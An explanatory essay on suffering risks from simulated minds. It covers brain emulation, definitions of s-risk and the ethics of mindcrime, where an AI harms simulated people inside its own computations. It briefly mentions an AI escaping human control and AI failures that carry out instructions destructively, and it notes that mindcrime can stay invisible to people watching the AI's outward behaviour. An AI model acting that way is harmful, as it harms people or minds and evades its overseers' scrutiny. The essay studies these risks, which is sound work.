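# Suffering risks from simulated minds: what they are and what they depend on

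## What is a simulated mind?

A simulated mind is a mind that a computer would produce by running a model of a person or some other creature. No one has knowingly built one. Some writers on the long-term future worry about them because software is easy to copy, so if simulated minds are possible and can suffer, someone could one day run enormous numbers of them in bad conditions. This danger is an example of a suffering risk, or s-risk, which is a risk of events that would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

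In the standard case, technicians preserve a woman's brain after her death, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. Software traces her neurons through the images and assembles a working model of her brain, which a computer then runs. A brain with nothing to sense or move would not function normally for long, so the model also needs a body and surroundings. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes three programs that work in a loop. A brain emulator calculates the activity of her neurons and sends out the signals that would have gone to her muscles. A body simulator turns those signals into movements of a virtual body and sends sensations back. An environment simulator keeps track of the room around her, so that when her virtual hand pushes a chair, the chair moves and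 the view changes. If the simulated woman has any experiences, she would seem to herself to be sitting in a room.

This is far beyond present technology. The nearest attempts involve the fruit fly. The company Eon Systems says it connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body, as reported in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Mineault (2026) examines several fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and says that nobody has uploaded a fly.

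### Four things that people run together

The phrase "simulated person" can mean a brain emulation, a person inside a simulated world, a predictive model of a person, or a character that a language model voices. An argument that works for one of these may fail for another.

The woman in the virtual room is a **brain emulation**: a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their causal workings at some chosen level of detail. The word comes from computer science, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's software by mimicking its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast this with a simulation in the narrow sense, which need only get the outward results right, and they give the contrast a mathematical form. Suppose that a brain has a state *x*, that a rule *f* carries this state from one moment to the next given the inputs *I*, and that a rule *g* turns the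 state into outputs *O*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model of the brain has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A giant table listing the right response to every sequence of inputs could produce the right outputs, but it would not be an emulation, because nothing inside it changes the way a brain does.

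This definition is too demanding if applied strictly. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny initial differences grow until the model behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that meets this standard behaves as the original might have, but not necessarily as it does.

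They also point out that the builders need a list of the brain's parts and the rules for how those parts affect each other, but don't need to understand the whole brain. So engineers could quite possibly build a working emulation without knowing how the brain gives rise to consciousness, or whether their copy is conscious.

A **person inside a simulated world** may have a simulated mind or a biological brain, because the term describes only where the person lives. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* in Cold Takes uses the example of *The Matrix*, whose heroes have ordinary biological bodies that machines have plugged into a virtual world, whereas the digital people he describes could exist as pure software. Conversely, an emulation could control a robot and live in the physical world.

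A **predictive model of a person** is any model that predicts what a person will do or say, whether or not it copies the workings of the brain. Karnofsky's example is the American football player Jerry Rice in the 1997 video game *Madden NFL 98*. The character runs, catches and responds to tackles roughly as the real Rice would, and presumably no one thinks it minds being tackled. Karnofsky then imagines the game improving until its Rice gives interviews, jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes exactly as the real Rice would. He concludes that this virtual Rice would have a mind that works just like the real one's.

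The behaviour alone doesn't establish that conclusion. The designers might have got the interviews right by copying Rice's brain, or they might have found some shortcut with nothing brain-like in it. Perhaps no shortcut could cover a whole life, but that claim needs a separate argument. The same gap appears in *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020), which considers a series of models of one person, written dm(k). The paper assumes that past some number k*, the models match the person's mind well enough to count as having a rudimentary consciousness. If k* does exist, someone who wanted only a forecast could accidentally create a mind and could harm it. Nick Bostrom calls moral harm done inside an AI's own computations "mindcrime".

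Research projects can be hard to classify. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists intend to collect over five years, amid doubts about the plan's usefulness and feasibility. The model might not be an emulation, although the word "twin" suggests one, because a model trained to fit data can predict well without reproducing the causes behind the data.

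The last of the four is a **character voiced by a language model**. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of whatever text it receives. If you ask one to answer as Napoleon, or as your grandmother based on her letters, it will write the kind of thing that person might have written. This doesn't require a brain scan. The same program can also play Napoleon in one conversation and Wellington in the next, or both at once. If such a system has experiences, it is therefore unclear whether they belong to the character or to the program that plays it.

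Writers define a related term, "digital mind", in incompatible ways. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, reserve it for computer systems capable of subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) defines it by traits that an outsider can check, and leaves open whether the systems experience anything. A sufficiently convincing character could one day meet the second definition without meeting the first.

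### Sentience, suffering and functionalism

If the woman in the virtual room touches a hot stove, the body simulator sends her brain model the signals that a burn would send. The model processes them, and the virtual hand jerks away. This happens whether or not the model feels pain. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. If the model is sentient, there may be pain as well as pain signals.

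Suffering is experience that feels bad to the one who has it and is serious enough to count morally against causing it. Some pain isn't suffering, such as a pleasant ache after a long walk, and grief or dread can be suffering without any bodily pain. Sentience matters so much to the ethics because, as *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) notes, philosophers generally regard the ability to feel states such as pain as enough to give a being moral status, which limits how we may treat it.

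Functionalism, a prominent view, holds that having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together, not on what they are made of. This would allow a computer program to be sentient, since silicon that did the same job as neurons would serve as well. People who hope to survive as software usually rely on something like this view. *Everything and More*, a philosophical paper on the prospects of whole brain emulation, presents it as a hypothesis of the project that a functional copy of a brain would keep all of the original's psychological features. A more specific version, computational functionalism, says that being in the right sort of computational state is necessary and sufficient for experience. Critics think this is probably false, and that experience may require living tissue.

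Whether computer systems could have subjective experience is disputed, and surveys can't settle it, but they give some idea of what people who have thought about the question believe. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 researchers and forecasters how likely it is that such systems are possible in principle. The median answer was 90%. Respondents judged brain simulations the type of system most likely to be capable of experience, though they expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already take digital minds seriously, so the 90% may not reflect the views of philosophers or neuroscientists in general.

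### What changes when a mind is software

If simulated minds are possible, they will differ from biological minds in several practical ways that explain why the worry about scale arises for software in particular.

The most important difference from biological minds is that simulated minds can be copied. A human baby takes nine months to produce and many more years to become an adult. Software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to hold it, so one scanned adult could become a million adults as fast as someone could supply the computers. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that an operator could delete a mind and immediately replace it with a newer one. They expect economic pressure to encourage this, leading to very large numbers of short lives.

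Computer chips run through their cycles millions of times faster than neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than ours, given enough hardware. They argue that for questions of welfare we should count time as the mind experiences it. At a thousandfold speed, a mind would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and a thousand copies would together experience a million.

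These figures assume abundant computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations would run more slowly than a brain if computing power is the bottleneck. They also point out that the speed of light limits how far apart the computers can be. The fastest nerve signals take about a millisecond to cross the brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so computers running a real-time emulation would add delays if they were further apart than that. By the same reasoning, a thousandfold speed-up would reduce the distance to 300 metres, which is still enough for a large building full of machines.

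An operator could also pause a software mind, save it and restart it later from the same point. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that if other copies exist, deleting one looks at worst like damage to property, since someone can restore it from backup. The paper treats whether anyone could copy a biological brain this way as an open question, and conjectures that no one could. While backups may make deletion less serious, they also make longer suffering possible, because a saved mind has no equivalent of the limit that death puts on how long an animal can suffer.

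Finally, whoever runs the environment simulator decides what the mind's surroundings are like. They need not resemble anything on Earth or follow the physics of our world, and the person inside may be unable to leave. Such surroundings aren't necessarily bad. Shulman and Bostrom spend most of their paper on minds whose lives would go far better than ours, without disease or ageing. But a simulated person would have only as much control over where they are and what happens to them as the operator allowed, whereas people in the physical world have at least some.

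### Three kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a model matches what it models. A model of a person can match that person in three quite different ways, and "accurate simulation" could mean any of them.

A model of you may have fidelity for prediction, meaning that it correctly predicts what you do, such as how you will vote. It may have fidelity for sentience, meaning that, like you, it can suffer. Or it may have fidelity for identity, meaning that it is you, and you have as much reason to fear what happens to it as you have to fear pain in your own future.

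Sandberg and Bostrom draw similar distinctions at the top of their scale of success for emulations. One level requires that the emulation can fill some social role and be accepted in it, for example by doing all the tasks of a job normally done by a human. In the limiting case, people who know the original person could not tell the emulation's responses from the original's. Another level requires the emulation to have conscious states of the kind the original would have had, and a third requires it to be a continuation of the original person. They say it is not obvious how these criteria relate to each other, and they set all three aside as too poorly understood for an engineering study.

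A system can predict your behaviour without feeling anything or being you. For example, a polling firm's formula may predict your vote from your age, postcode and past votes. A sentient system could also lack the other two properties. An emulation could have the full range of human behaviour but resemble no one in particular, perhaps because its makers averaged data from many brains. It might be able to suffer as much as anyone, but it would be useless for predicting your vote and would not be you.

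It is harder to say whether an emulation could be you without predicting your behavior or being sentient. Suppose an emulation of you is you, and it then spends thirty years in a virtual city. Its politics may change so much that it no longer predicts how the biological you would vote, but people do not usually become someone else by changing their minds. Identity without sentience is the strangest combination, and it makes sense only on some views of what a person is, such as the view that someone in an irreversible coma is still the same person.

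Even if a simulation predicted the original mind perfectly and was sentient, its identity would still be an open question. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one.

### What the scenarios need

For simulated minds to bring about suffering on an astronomical scale, four things would have to be true together:

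1. Someone is able to build such minds, whether by scanning brains or by some other route.
2. Someone has a motive to run a great many of them. The motive might have nothing to do with suffering, as when a company wants cheap labour or a forecaster wants better predictions.
3. The minds are sentient.
4. Their circumstances make them suffer. The law would not protect them as things stand: *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that digital people would by default have no legally protected rights, and that almost nobody has tried to work out what such protections could look like.

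The list leaves out identity because a simulated copy of you can suffer just as much if it is really someone else. Whether the copy is you affects whether you should fear for yourself. Prediction is relevant only to the second condition, as one reason someone might want to run such models.

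## What makes a scenario a suffering risk?

Calling suffering "astronomical" means little without a point of comparison. Writers on s-risks have compared it either with all the suffering that has ever existed on Earth or with the suffering that we should expect in the future. Some scenarios with simulated minds qualify as s-risks under one comparison but not the other.

### How the definitions developed

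The idea goes back to Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), an essay he kept revising until 2019. Tomasik considers how colonising space could multiply suffering. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets. Powerful civilisations might simulate the evolution of life, or simulate wars in order to plan them. Their computers might also depend on "suffering subroutines", component programs similar enough to the pain processes in our brains that they would suffer. His central claim is that colonisation would probably cause more suffering than it prevents. He sets no threshold for how much more, so even a modest increase would make the claim true.

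*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) sets a threshold for suffering risks. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who wrote the essay, credit Tomasik with more or less coining the term. On their definition, an event poses a suffering risk if it would cause a "cosmically significant" amount of suffering, and they judge significance by comparing that amount with the future suffering that we should expect and could influence. The comparison with future suffering may be a later addition, because Althaus and Gloor last edited the essay in August 2019 and people who quoted it in 2017 gave a different wording.

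*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of astronomical amounts of severe suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Max Daniel used nearly the same words in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk *S-risks*, as did Tobias Baumann in a 2022 book.

Both the older and newer wordings are in use. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by DiGiovanni, uses the comparison with the future. In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) uses the same comparison to answer the opening question, then switches to the comparison with Earth's past a few questions later without noting the change.

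A smaller difference is that DiGiovanni's definition requires the suffering to be severe, while Althaus and Gloor's does not. Suppose 10^30 simulated clerks each spent an afternoon mildly bored. If small discomforts add up, this might be a cosmically significant amount of suffering, even though no clerk suffers severely. Requiring severe suffering rules the case out. DiGiovanni also specifies that the suffering is involuntary, which excludes hardships people choose, such as a long fast.

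### Two definitions and three cases

Let *S* be the suffering that an event would cause and *H* all the suffering on Earth so far. Let *E* be the future suffering that we should expect and could influence. This is an average over the possible futures, in which each future counts in proportion to its probability:

E = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + p₃S₃ + …

On the historical definition, the event is an s-risk if *S* is vastly greater than *H*. On the relative definition, it is an s-risk if *S* is a significant fraction of *E*.

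The restriction to suffering we could influence matters in practice because, as Althaus and Gloor point out, there may be far more suffering beyond our influence than within it. If enormous numbers of aliens were going to suffer in galaxies we can never reach, including their suffering would make *E* so large that nothing humans did could be significant.

There is no agreed number for "vastly" or "significant". The closest is a footnote in *A typology of s-risks*, where Baumann (2018) requires several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more suffering than exists currently, rather than more than all suffering so far.

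The two definitions give these results for three scenarios:

| Scenario | Historical definition | Relative definition |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tortures one simulated person | Not an s-risk | Not an s-risk |
| A billion simulated people suffer for a year | Not an s-risk | An s-risk only if we expect little other suffering |
| A small share of a galaxy-wide civilisation suffers | An s-risk | An s-risk unless we expect far worse |

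Daniel uses a story from the television series *Black Mirror* as an example with a single victim. A man named Matt wants Greta, a human mind copied into software, to run her owner's household. When she refuses, he speeds up her simulation so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel says this is not an s-risk. One mind's suffering would qualify only if it lasted many times longer than the suffering of everyone in history combined.

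A billion simulated people suffering for a year would be among the worst things that ever happened, but it would not vastly exceed the suffering humans have already experienced unless each simulated person suffered far more intensely than a human being can. About eight billion people are alive now, so humanity lives through a billion person-years roughly every six or seven weeks. Most of that time isn't severe suffering, but some of it is, and the past contains many centuries of famine, disease and war. Sotala and Gloor think future technology may make suffering beyond the human range possible.

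On the relative definition, whether a billion person-years of torment counts as a suffering risk depends on how much other suffering we expect in the future. If someone is confident that humans will stay on Earth, close their factory farms and die out peacefully in a few centuries, it could be a large part of all the suffering they expect. It would be a tiny fraction for someone who takes seriously the chance of an interstellar civilisation full of miserable minds. "Cosmically significant" could also be read as setting an absolute minimum, which would exclude this case regardless of what else we expect, but Althaus and Gloor explain the phrase only in relative terms.

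With a galaxy-wide civilisation, the definitions can disagree in the opposite direction, so that a scenario meets the historical definition but not the relative one. Sotala and Gloor cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one mind in a million around just one such star were suffering, there would be 10^19 victims, more than a billion times the number of people now alive. That plausibly meets the historical definition easily. Now suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a future with 10^30 victims, each suffering about as much. The expected number of victims is then at least 10^29. The 10^19 victims are at most one ten-billionth of that, so this forecaster could not call them significant in the relative sense.

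Under the relative definition, pessimists will count fewer scenarios as s-risks than optimists do, and good news about the future will turn some lesser catastrophes into s-risks. This definition is useful for someone deciding what to work on, who may reasonably drop a scenario after learning that others are ten billion times worse. The historical definition is better for describing scenarios, because people with very different forecasts can still agree on whether one qualifies. With it, we can also ask, without first predicting everything else that might go wrong, whether simulated minds could cause an s-risk.

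Under the historical definition, a scenario can be an s-risk however unlikely it is. Sotala and Gloor treat probability separately: for them, a risk deserves effort only if it is likely enough and something can be done about it.

### S-risks and existential risks

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Althaus and Gloor complain that this definition puts an empty universe in the same category as one full of suffering, and that many people say "existential risk" when they mean only extinction.

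They give an example of an event that they consider an s-risk but not an existential risk. A future already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and the event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. There is then one unhappy individual for every ten billion happy ones, which in a population the size of today's would be less than one person. The civilisation as a whole is flourishing, so it's hard to say that the event has drastically curtailed its potential. They concede in a footnote that it has done so in a weak sense, because the future would have been better if those 10^25 individuals had been happy. But the number of unhappy individuals is still over a thousand trillion times the number of people alive today.

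The example fits the historical definition better than their own. Their definition requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering, but they don't give a figure for how much suffering to expect. Someone who expected 10^34 unhappy beings would have to say that the event isn't an s-risk, because 10^25 is a tiny fraction of that number.

Daniel originally introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. Bostrom had charted risks by how many individuals they affect and how badly, and Daniel placed s-risks at the extreme of both. Sotala and Gloor note that a later version of the chart includes a "hellish" severity, worse than terminal, but that Bostrom placed no concrete outcomes there. They think some outcomes belong there, since many people regard certain lives as worse than death and a whole civilisation might end up living such lives. LessWrong's *Risks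 of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* likewise treats s-risks as existential risks on Bostrom's original definition, because they threaten to curtail our potential.

Daniel later qualified his position, saying in a passage updated in June 2019 that some s-risks may not be existential risks. His example is a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone could regard this as humanity reaching its full potential, but only if they think the happiness outweighs the suffering.

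The disagreement is therefore mostly about the word "potential". Baumann sets out both sides. If potential means the growth and achievements of a civilisation, all four combinations are possible:

- An AI that escapes human control could be both an s-risk and an existential risk.
- An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe with no suffering in it.
- A thriving civilisation that relied on suffering subroutines would be the scene of an s-risk but not of an existential catastrophe.
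- A utopia would be neither.

But if the only potential worth having is a future without severe suffering, every s-risk is automatically an existential risk as well.

The answer depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses defining it simply as human extinction, and objects that this leaves out outcomes that would be similarly bad without killing everyone. The definition would exclude, for example, a civilisation that survived and tormented simulated minds for a billion years. Extinction also doesn't guarantee an end to suffering, because humans might leave behind machines that went on creating minds in misery.

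### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering would come about. An **incidental** s-risk arises as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Those responsible may be indifferent to the suffering, or they may dislike it but be unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. An **agential** s-risk arises when someone causes harm on purpose, for example out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. A **natural** s-risk requires no powerful agent, for example if wild animals were suffering on a great many planets.

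Simulated minds can be incidental or agential s-risks. Baumann lists as incidental the simulations run for entertainment or to gain information, such as an AI's attempts to predict how people will behave. If a dictator simulated his enemies to punish them, that would be agential. Simulated minds seem unlikely to be a natural s-risk, since somebody has to build the computers. Even a simulation of wild animals on an uninhabited planet would be incidental. Baumann also classifies the spread of real wildlife to other planets as incidental if a human civilisation causes it.

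Greta's treatment would be hard to classify even if it happened to trillions of people like her. Matt causes her suffering deliberately, which suggests an agential risk, but he has nothing against her and would presumably be just as happy if she obeyed at once, which suggests an incidental one. Daniel uses the story to show that severe suffering doesn't require evil intent, and he treats conflict as a route to s-risks distinct from both malice and accident. Baumann classes threats made during a conflict as agential. By that standard, Matt's treatment of Greta is agential too, because her suffering is his means of getting what he wants, not a by-product. Entertainment is also hard to classify. An audience that enjoys a simulated battle without caring whether the soldiers feel anything causes harm incidentally, but an audience that would lose interest if the soldiers felt nothing is closer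 to sadistic.

How far we can rely on progress to prevent suffering depends on whether the suffering is intended or a side effect. Most people care at least a little about suffering, so if technology made it cheap to achieve the same goals without it, they might well do so. Baumann sees some merit in this argument, though factory farming shows that people often accept the cheapest method however much suffering it causes. As he points out in his FAQ, the argument doesn't apply to malice or escalating conflict, where someone wants the victim to suffer and better technology makes suffering easier to inflict.

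### Can happiness make up for suffering?

Under both definitions, only the amount of suffering matters, so a future in which a small share of a vast population suffers can qualify as an s-risk however happy everyone else is. Most of the ethical disagreement is about what we should give up to prevent such a future, and whether it might be worth having despite the suffering.

Classical utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering, treating the two as symmetrical. According to Sotala and Gloor, it may count 10^20 happy lives as being as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. A classical utilitarian would prefer a future with no suffering, but could accept an astronomical amount if a still larger amount of happiness were impossible without it. Refusing to accept any suffering for the sake of greater happiness seems extreme, because it would mean that a flourishing civilisation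 lasting a billion years was worse than an empty universe if one of its members once had a terrible day.

Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers more in total than everyone in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people whose lives are mostly suffering outnumber people whose lives are mostly happy at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true across all the people who will ever live. They think a classical utilitarian might tolerate either of the first two for the sake of later happiness, but would want to avoid the third under all circumstances. This is only roughly right, because the two net categories compare numbers of people, while a utilitarian also cares how much each person enjoys or suffers, so a minority of ecstatic lives could in theory outweigh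 a majority of slightly bad ones.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that prioritize reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, over other goals. DiGiovanni describes several versions. In some, suffering counts for more than happiness, so only a great deal of happiness can justify a little suffering. In others, certain kinds of suffering have lexical priority, meaning that no amount of other goods can compensate for them. According to a related view, the Asymmetry, it is bad to create someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create someone with a happy life.

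Many people find at least one of the intuitions behind these views persuasive. If a happy person is never created, nobody misses out, but a miserable person who is created does suffer. And it can seem monstrous to tell a torture victim that their agony is justified because it gave many strangers pleasant afternoons. But Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that it has proved remarkably difficult to turn the idea that creating happy people is neutral into an acceptable ranking of outcomes. Some philosophers avoid the difficulty by saying that a new life is neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desires at all, which would make almost every birth a change for the worse.

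It is possible to be quite strongly suffering-focused and still welcome some futures that contain an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor define a person's normative exchange rate as how much happiness it takes, by that person's values, to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Call this rate *r*. A future with expected happiness *P* and expected suffering *S* is then worth having if

P / S > r.

In their example of 10^35 happy and 10^25 unhappy individuals, the ratio of happiness to suffering is 10^10, assuming that the lives are equally long and the happiness is as intense as the suffering. A classical utilitarian, whose exchange rate *r* is 1, will approve of this future, and so will someone who thinks it takes a million happy lives to make up for one miserable one. Only someone with an exchange rate above ten billion, or a lexical view on which no exchange rate exists, will reject it. All of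 these people can agree that preventing the 10^25 unhappy lives would make things better.

A different approach is to ask whether anyone is entitled to gamble on such a future. Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, points out that "risk" and "disaster" are value-laden words, since calling an outcome a disaster means judging it very bad. He considers a future with many horrible lives and many fortunate ones a disaster, but not a lifeless planet that stays lifeless. He also doubts that anything has positive value, a view few readers will share.

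Knutsson's argument about risk doesn't depend on that doubt. Someone driving a badly injured person to hospital may reasonably drive a little faster than usual, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians. Endangering them to make someone's pleasure more intense would be much harder to justify. Knutsson calls a benefit "pure" if it doesn't reduce anything bad, and suggests that creating new happy people may be such a benefit. If so, pursuing a vast and happy future would expose some individuals to a risk of extreme suffering for a pure benefit. They wouldn't have consented, and they wouldn't be the ones who gained, because the people who suffered if things went badly would be different from those who would have existed and been happy if things had gone well.

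This argument may persuade people who value happiness but think there are limits on what we may do to others to produce it. Parenthood is an awkward case for the argument, since parents also expose a child to some risk of a terrible life without asking, although the same child may enjoy a good one instead. Classical utilitarians will reject the distinction between pure and other benefits. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that gambling on a mixed future is wrong, not that the future itself would be a disaster.

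### Do animals belong in the baseline?

The historical definition refers to all suffering on Earth so far. Read literally, that includes animal suffering, which greatly increases the total. Baumann notes that wild animals are the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, and they existed for hundreds of millions of years before people did. Farming has added more suffering, and DiGiovanni cites figures showing that farmers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, rising to about 70 billion by 2020.

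A simulation whose inhabitants suffer a hundred times as much as all humans in history is an s-risk if the comparison is with human suffering alone, but it might fall far short of the threshold if the comparison includes every creature that has ever lived.

Anyone who worries about simulated minds will find it hard to defend leaving animals out of an estimate of past suffering. They think a mind made of software would matter because it could suffer, and the same reasoning applies to a pig. In an introduction to the subject, Baumann (2017) compares the neglect of digital beings to discrimination against animals. Including animals does make the estimate harder. We have some idea of how many people have lived and what their lives were like, but we would also have to decide how badly a fish can suffer and whether insects suffer at all.

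Animals should be counted in both the baseline and the scenario compared with it, or in neither. If the baseline included only human suffering but the scenario included animal suffering too, factory farming might already be an s-risk that has come true. Baumann says it isn't one, because it does not exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Leaving animals out of both would deprive writers on s-risks of their main historical precedent, since they cite factory farming to show how technology and indifference can cause immense suffering without anyone wishing for it. Including animals in both raises the threshold that the suffering of simulated people would have to reach, but any simulated animals who can suffer would also count towards it.

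## Could an AI create suffering people just by predicting what people will do?

An AI predicting how people would react to something might model them in so much detail that the models were people too, and some of those people could suffer, even if nobody intended it. Whether this could happen depends on how much detail accurate predictions need and how much detail a mind needs, and nobody knows either.

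Nick Bostrom named this kind of harm "mind crime" in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes ways that a project to build a very capable AI could go disastrously wrong. Katja Grace summarises the chapter in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a post for an online reading group. Mind crime happens inside the AI. Bostrom's example is an AI that simulates humans to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys the simulations. Two of the other failures happen in the outside world, when the AI carries out its instructions in a destructive way that nobody foresaw or turns resources that people need into infrastructure for its own goal. An AI that commits mind crime might never hurt anyone in the outside world, so people who watched only its behaviour would see nothing wrong.

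For this reason Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that regulators may need to monitor what happens in AIs' private thought. Some writers now use the term more loosely. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025) applies it to any abuse, exploitation or suffering of digital minds.

### The argument step by step

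The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument six years before Bostrom's book, in an essay called *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). He develops it further in Arbital's *Mindcrime*, a page on a website that explained ideas about AI. It has four steps:

1. An AI that deals with people gains from predicting them.
2. Better predictions may call for more detailed models.
3. A detailed enough model of a person may itself be a person.
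4. The AI may run and discard many such models for each real human.

Predicting people is useful even for an AI with a mundane job. Arbital gives the example of reading the directions on a toaster oven, where it helps to work out what the writer meant.

The link between accuracy and detail is less certain. Arbital's introductory page compares modelling a person to modelling an aeroplane. A rough model might contain only the plane's shape, mass and engine power. Engineers who need to know more calculate how air flows over the wings, and as they add detail, their calculations increasingly resemble a simulated flight. But some accurate predictions need very little detail. An insurer can use a table of its customers' ages to forecast how many will die next year, without modelling any of them as individuals. Detail is more likely to matter when an AI is predicting what a particular person will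 say in a situation they have never faced.

Yudkowsky thinks it likely, but not certain, that a detailed model of a person would itself be a person. People talk about their own experiences, so a complete model has to predict that too. If the AI asks a very accurate model of Yudkowsky whether it is conscious, the model will answer yes, perhaps for much the same reason that he would. It would then seem arbitrary to say that he has experiences but the model doesn't. As with the virtual Jerry Rice, the argument applies only to models that get the answers right by reproducing what goes on in the original's head, and it assumes something like functionalism.

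The harm doesn't depend on whether the model is the same person as the original. According to Arbital, an AI's model of a man called Fred might be a person without being Fred, or even being human.

Much of Yudkowsky's objection is to deleting these models, which he regards as killing. If a model was content until the AI deleted it, the deletion might be a serious wrong, but it would not add to an s-risk because it would cause no suffering. In a comment on Arbital, Phil Goetz makes the related complaint that the page switches between "sapient", which roughly means intelligent, and "sentient", although the two words differ in meaning and moral implications.

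If the models are sentient, some of them would probably suffer, because the people they represent do. If Fred is unhappy, or might be, the AI will consider hypotheses in which he is unhappy. An AI predicting how a city would respond to a famine would have to model hungry people.

Arbital lists other ways an AI could end up with minds inside it. One of the AI's component programs, such as the one that allocates memory, might work best if it were a conscious agent. The AI might also model possible future versions of itself. Conscious components might not feel pleasure or pain, in which case the AI would create and delete minds that did not suffer.

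### Running a thousand Freds

An AI might run many models of Fred because it doesn't know what he is like. Each model can be a different guess about him, and the AI can keep the ones that match what he does.

Solomonoff induction is an idealised version of this method. Suppose that *x* is a record of everything the AI has observed so far, written as a string of 0s and 1s. The method considers every possible computer program and keeps those whose output begins with *x*. Shorter programs count for more: a program that is ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Let *M(x)* be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*. The probability that the next observation is a 1 is then

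P(1 | x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

where *x1* means *x* followed by a 1. If the record includes human behaviour, some of the surviving programs will presumably simulate a world with humans in it. No real computer could do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce the next digit. Arbital offers it as an admittedly unrealistic example.

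Particle filters are a practical relative, and engineers use them for jobs such as working out where a robot is. Each "particle" is one guess about the hidden facts. Here is how a simple filter might work for Fred, with made-up numbers:

1. The AI creates 1,000 candidate Freds. In 600 of them he is worried about money, and in 400 he isn't.
2. It runs each candidate through the day. Half of the worried Freds ask for overtime, and so do a tenth of the others, which makes 300 and 40.
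3. The real Fred asks for overtime. The AI discards the 660 candidates who didn't.
4. It copies the remaining 340, with small variations, until it has 1,000 again. About 882 of the new candidates are worried about money.

The AI repeats this every day, and its candidates become more like Fred. (Most particle filters weight each candidate before copying, while this one only keeps or discards it, but the effect is similar.) If the real Fred is miserable, the AI will gradually fill its memory with miserable candidates, because they make the best predictions.

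When engineers track a robot, each particle is only a few numbers for its position and direction, and no one thinks these numbers can suffer. Mindcrime occurs only if each candidate is a working model of a whole person, or of enough of one to suffer. If so, and if the AI did this for all 8 billion people on Earth, it would be running 8 trillion candidates at a time. On a day when everyone's candidates did as badly as Fred's, it would discard more than 5 trillion of them.

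### Could an AI predict people without simulating them?

An efficient predictor may have no use for whole simulated people. It can work directly with the probabilities of a person's traits. In Fred's case, the AI could replace the thousand candidates with a single number, 0.6, for the probability that he is worried about money. When Fred asks for overtime, it updates this number using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

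P(worried | asks) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.88.

Now suppose that Fred would accept a night shift with probability 0.7 if he is worried about money and 0.2 if he isn't. The AI's forecast that he will accept is

0.88 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.2 ≈ 0.64.

This AI reaches about the same answer the thousand candidates would have given, without simulating any version of Fred. Arbital grants that an AI advanced enough to model human intelligence in detail would usually be advanced enough to avoid simulating people by brute force. It would also have a selfish reason to avoid this, since simulating a whole person to learn one fact wastes computing power.

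The arithmetic is easy here because Fred has only one trait. If he had 50 yes-or-no traits, they could combine in 2^50 ways, over a thousand trillion. If all the traits affected each other, the AI might be unable to work through every combination. Engineers use particle filters in such cases, because a sample of a few thousand combinations is better than nothing. So the objection is most convincing where the AI can treat a person's traits separately, or where it has learned a shortcut from past behaviour.

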